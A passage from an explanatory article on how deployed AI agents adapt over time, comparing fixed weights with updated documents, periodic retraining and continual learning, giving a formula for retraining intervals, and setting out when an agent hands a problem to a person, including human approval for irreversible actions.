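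Text is less suitable for skills that are hard to describe. Whether Cursor Tab should show a suggestion depends on many small cues in the code that would be difficult to write down as rules. An agent that relies on memory may also miss the right record, or reuse a solution that worked before the rules changed. Syed and colleagues warn that it can recall one user's health data in another user's session. Keeping a separate memory for each customer reduces that risk and limits the damage from a false record to one customer.

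Behdin and colleagues allow that in-context adaptation can count as continual learning, but leave open whether a limited context is enough. An agent with frozen weights and a growing memory keeps adapting, so even if their argument is sound, it doesn't follow that developers should keep changing the weights.

### Choosing how to adapt

The best choice depends on how fast relevant things change, how good the feedback is, and how much a mistake costs:

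| Approach | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights, with documents and tools kept up to date | Changes are easy to write down; mistakes are costly; feedback is scarce or easy to fake |
| Periodic retraining | Skills go out of date over weeks or months; reliable labels arrive late; each version needs thorough testing |
| Continual learning | Conditions change within hours or days; feedback is fast, plentiful and hard to fake; single mistakes are cheap and reversible |

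Continual learning suits Lyft's matching because completed trips give reliable feedback within the hour, and a poor match usually delays someone by a few minutes. The shop's refund agent should have fixed weights and an up-to-date policy document, because fraudsters would try to influence anything it learned from customers.

For periodic retraining, a simple calculation gives the interval. Suppose each round costs R, including the tests, and the daily loss from using an outdated agent starts at zero and grows by a every day. Retraining every T days then costs an average of R/T + aT/2 per day, which is lowest when

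T = √(2R/a)

If a round of retraining costs $5,000 and the daily loss grows by $10 every day, the best interval between rounds is about 32 days. If the loss grows 100 times as fast, the interval shrinks only tenfold, to about three days. The formula assumes steady change, so after a sudden change it is better to retrain as soon as an alarm and a check of outcomes confirm the problem.

### When to decline or hand over a problem

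An agent will meet some problems before it is ready for them, however it adapts. It should hand a problem to a person when the probability of a mistake multiplied by its cost is higher than the cost of the person's time. If a person costs $2 per problem and a wrong answer costs $20, the agent should hand over any problem it has more than a 10% chance of getting wrong. If no qualified person is available, it should decline the problem.

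For very costly mistakes, an agent's record can't establish that its error rate is below the limit. If deleting the wrong files would cost $20,000, the limit is one error in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is that low would take about 30,000 similar deletions without a mistake, all made under conditions that still hold. Syed and colleagues place healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems in their highest risk tier because failures there can be irreversible. A person should approve irreversible actions in such settings even if the agent has a perfect record.

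The agent's confidence is not a sufficient guide, since KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% in games it was about to lose. Other warning signs are a request that fits no known class, documents that contradict each other, and a recent alarm about a class whose outcomes nobody has checked yet.

Handing problems to a person also produces new labels, because the person's answers show what the agent should have done. But these labels cover only the problems that seemed difficult. Staff should also check a random sample of the rest, or they won't notice when the right answers to easy problems change.
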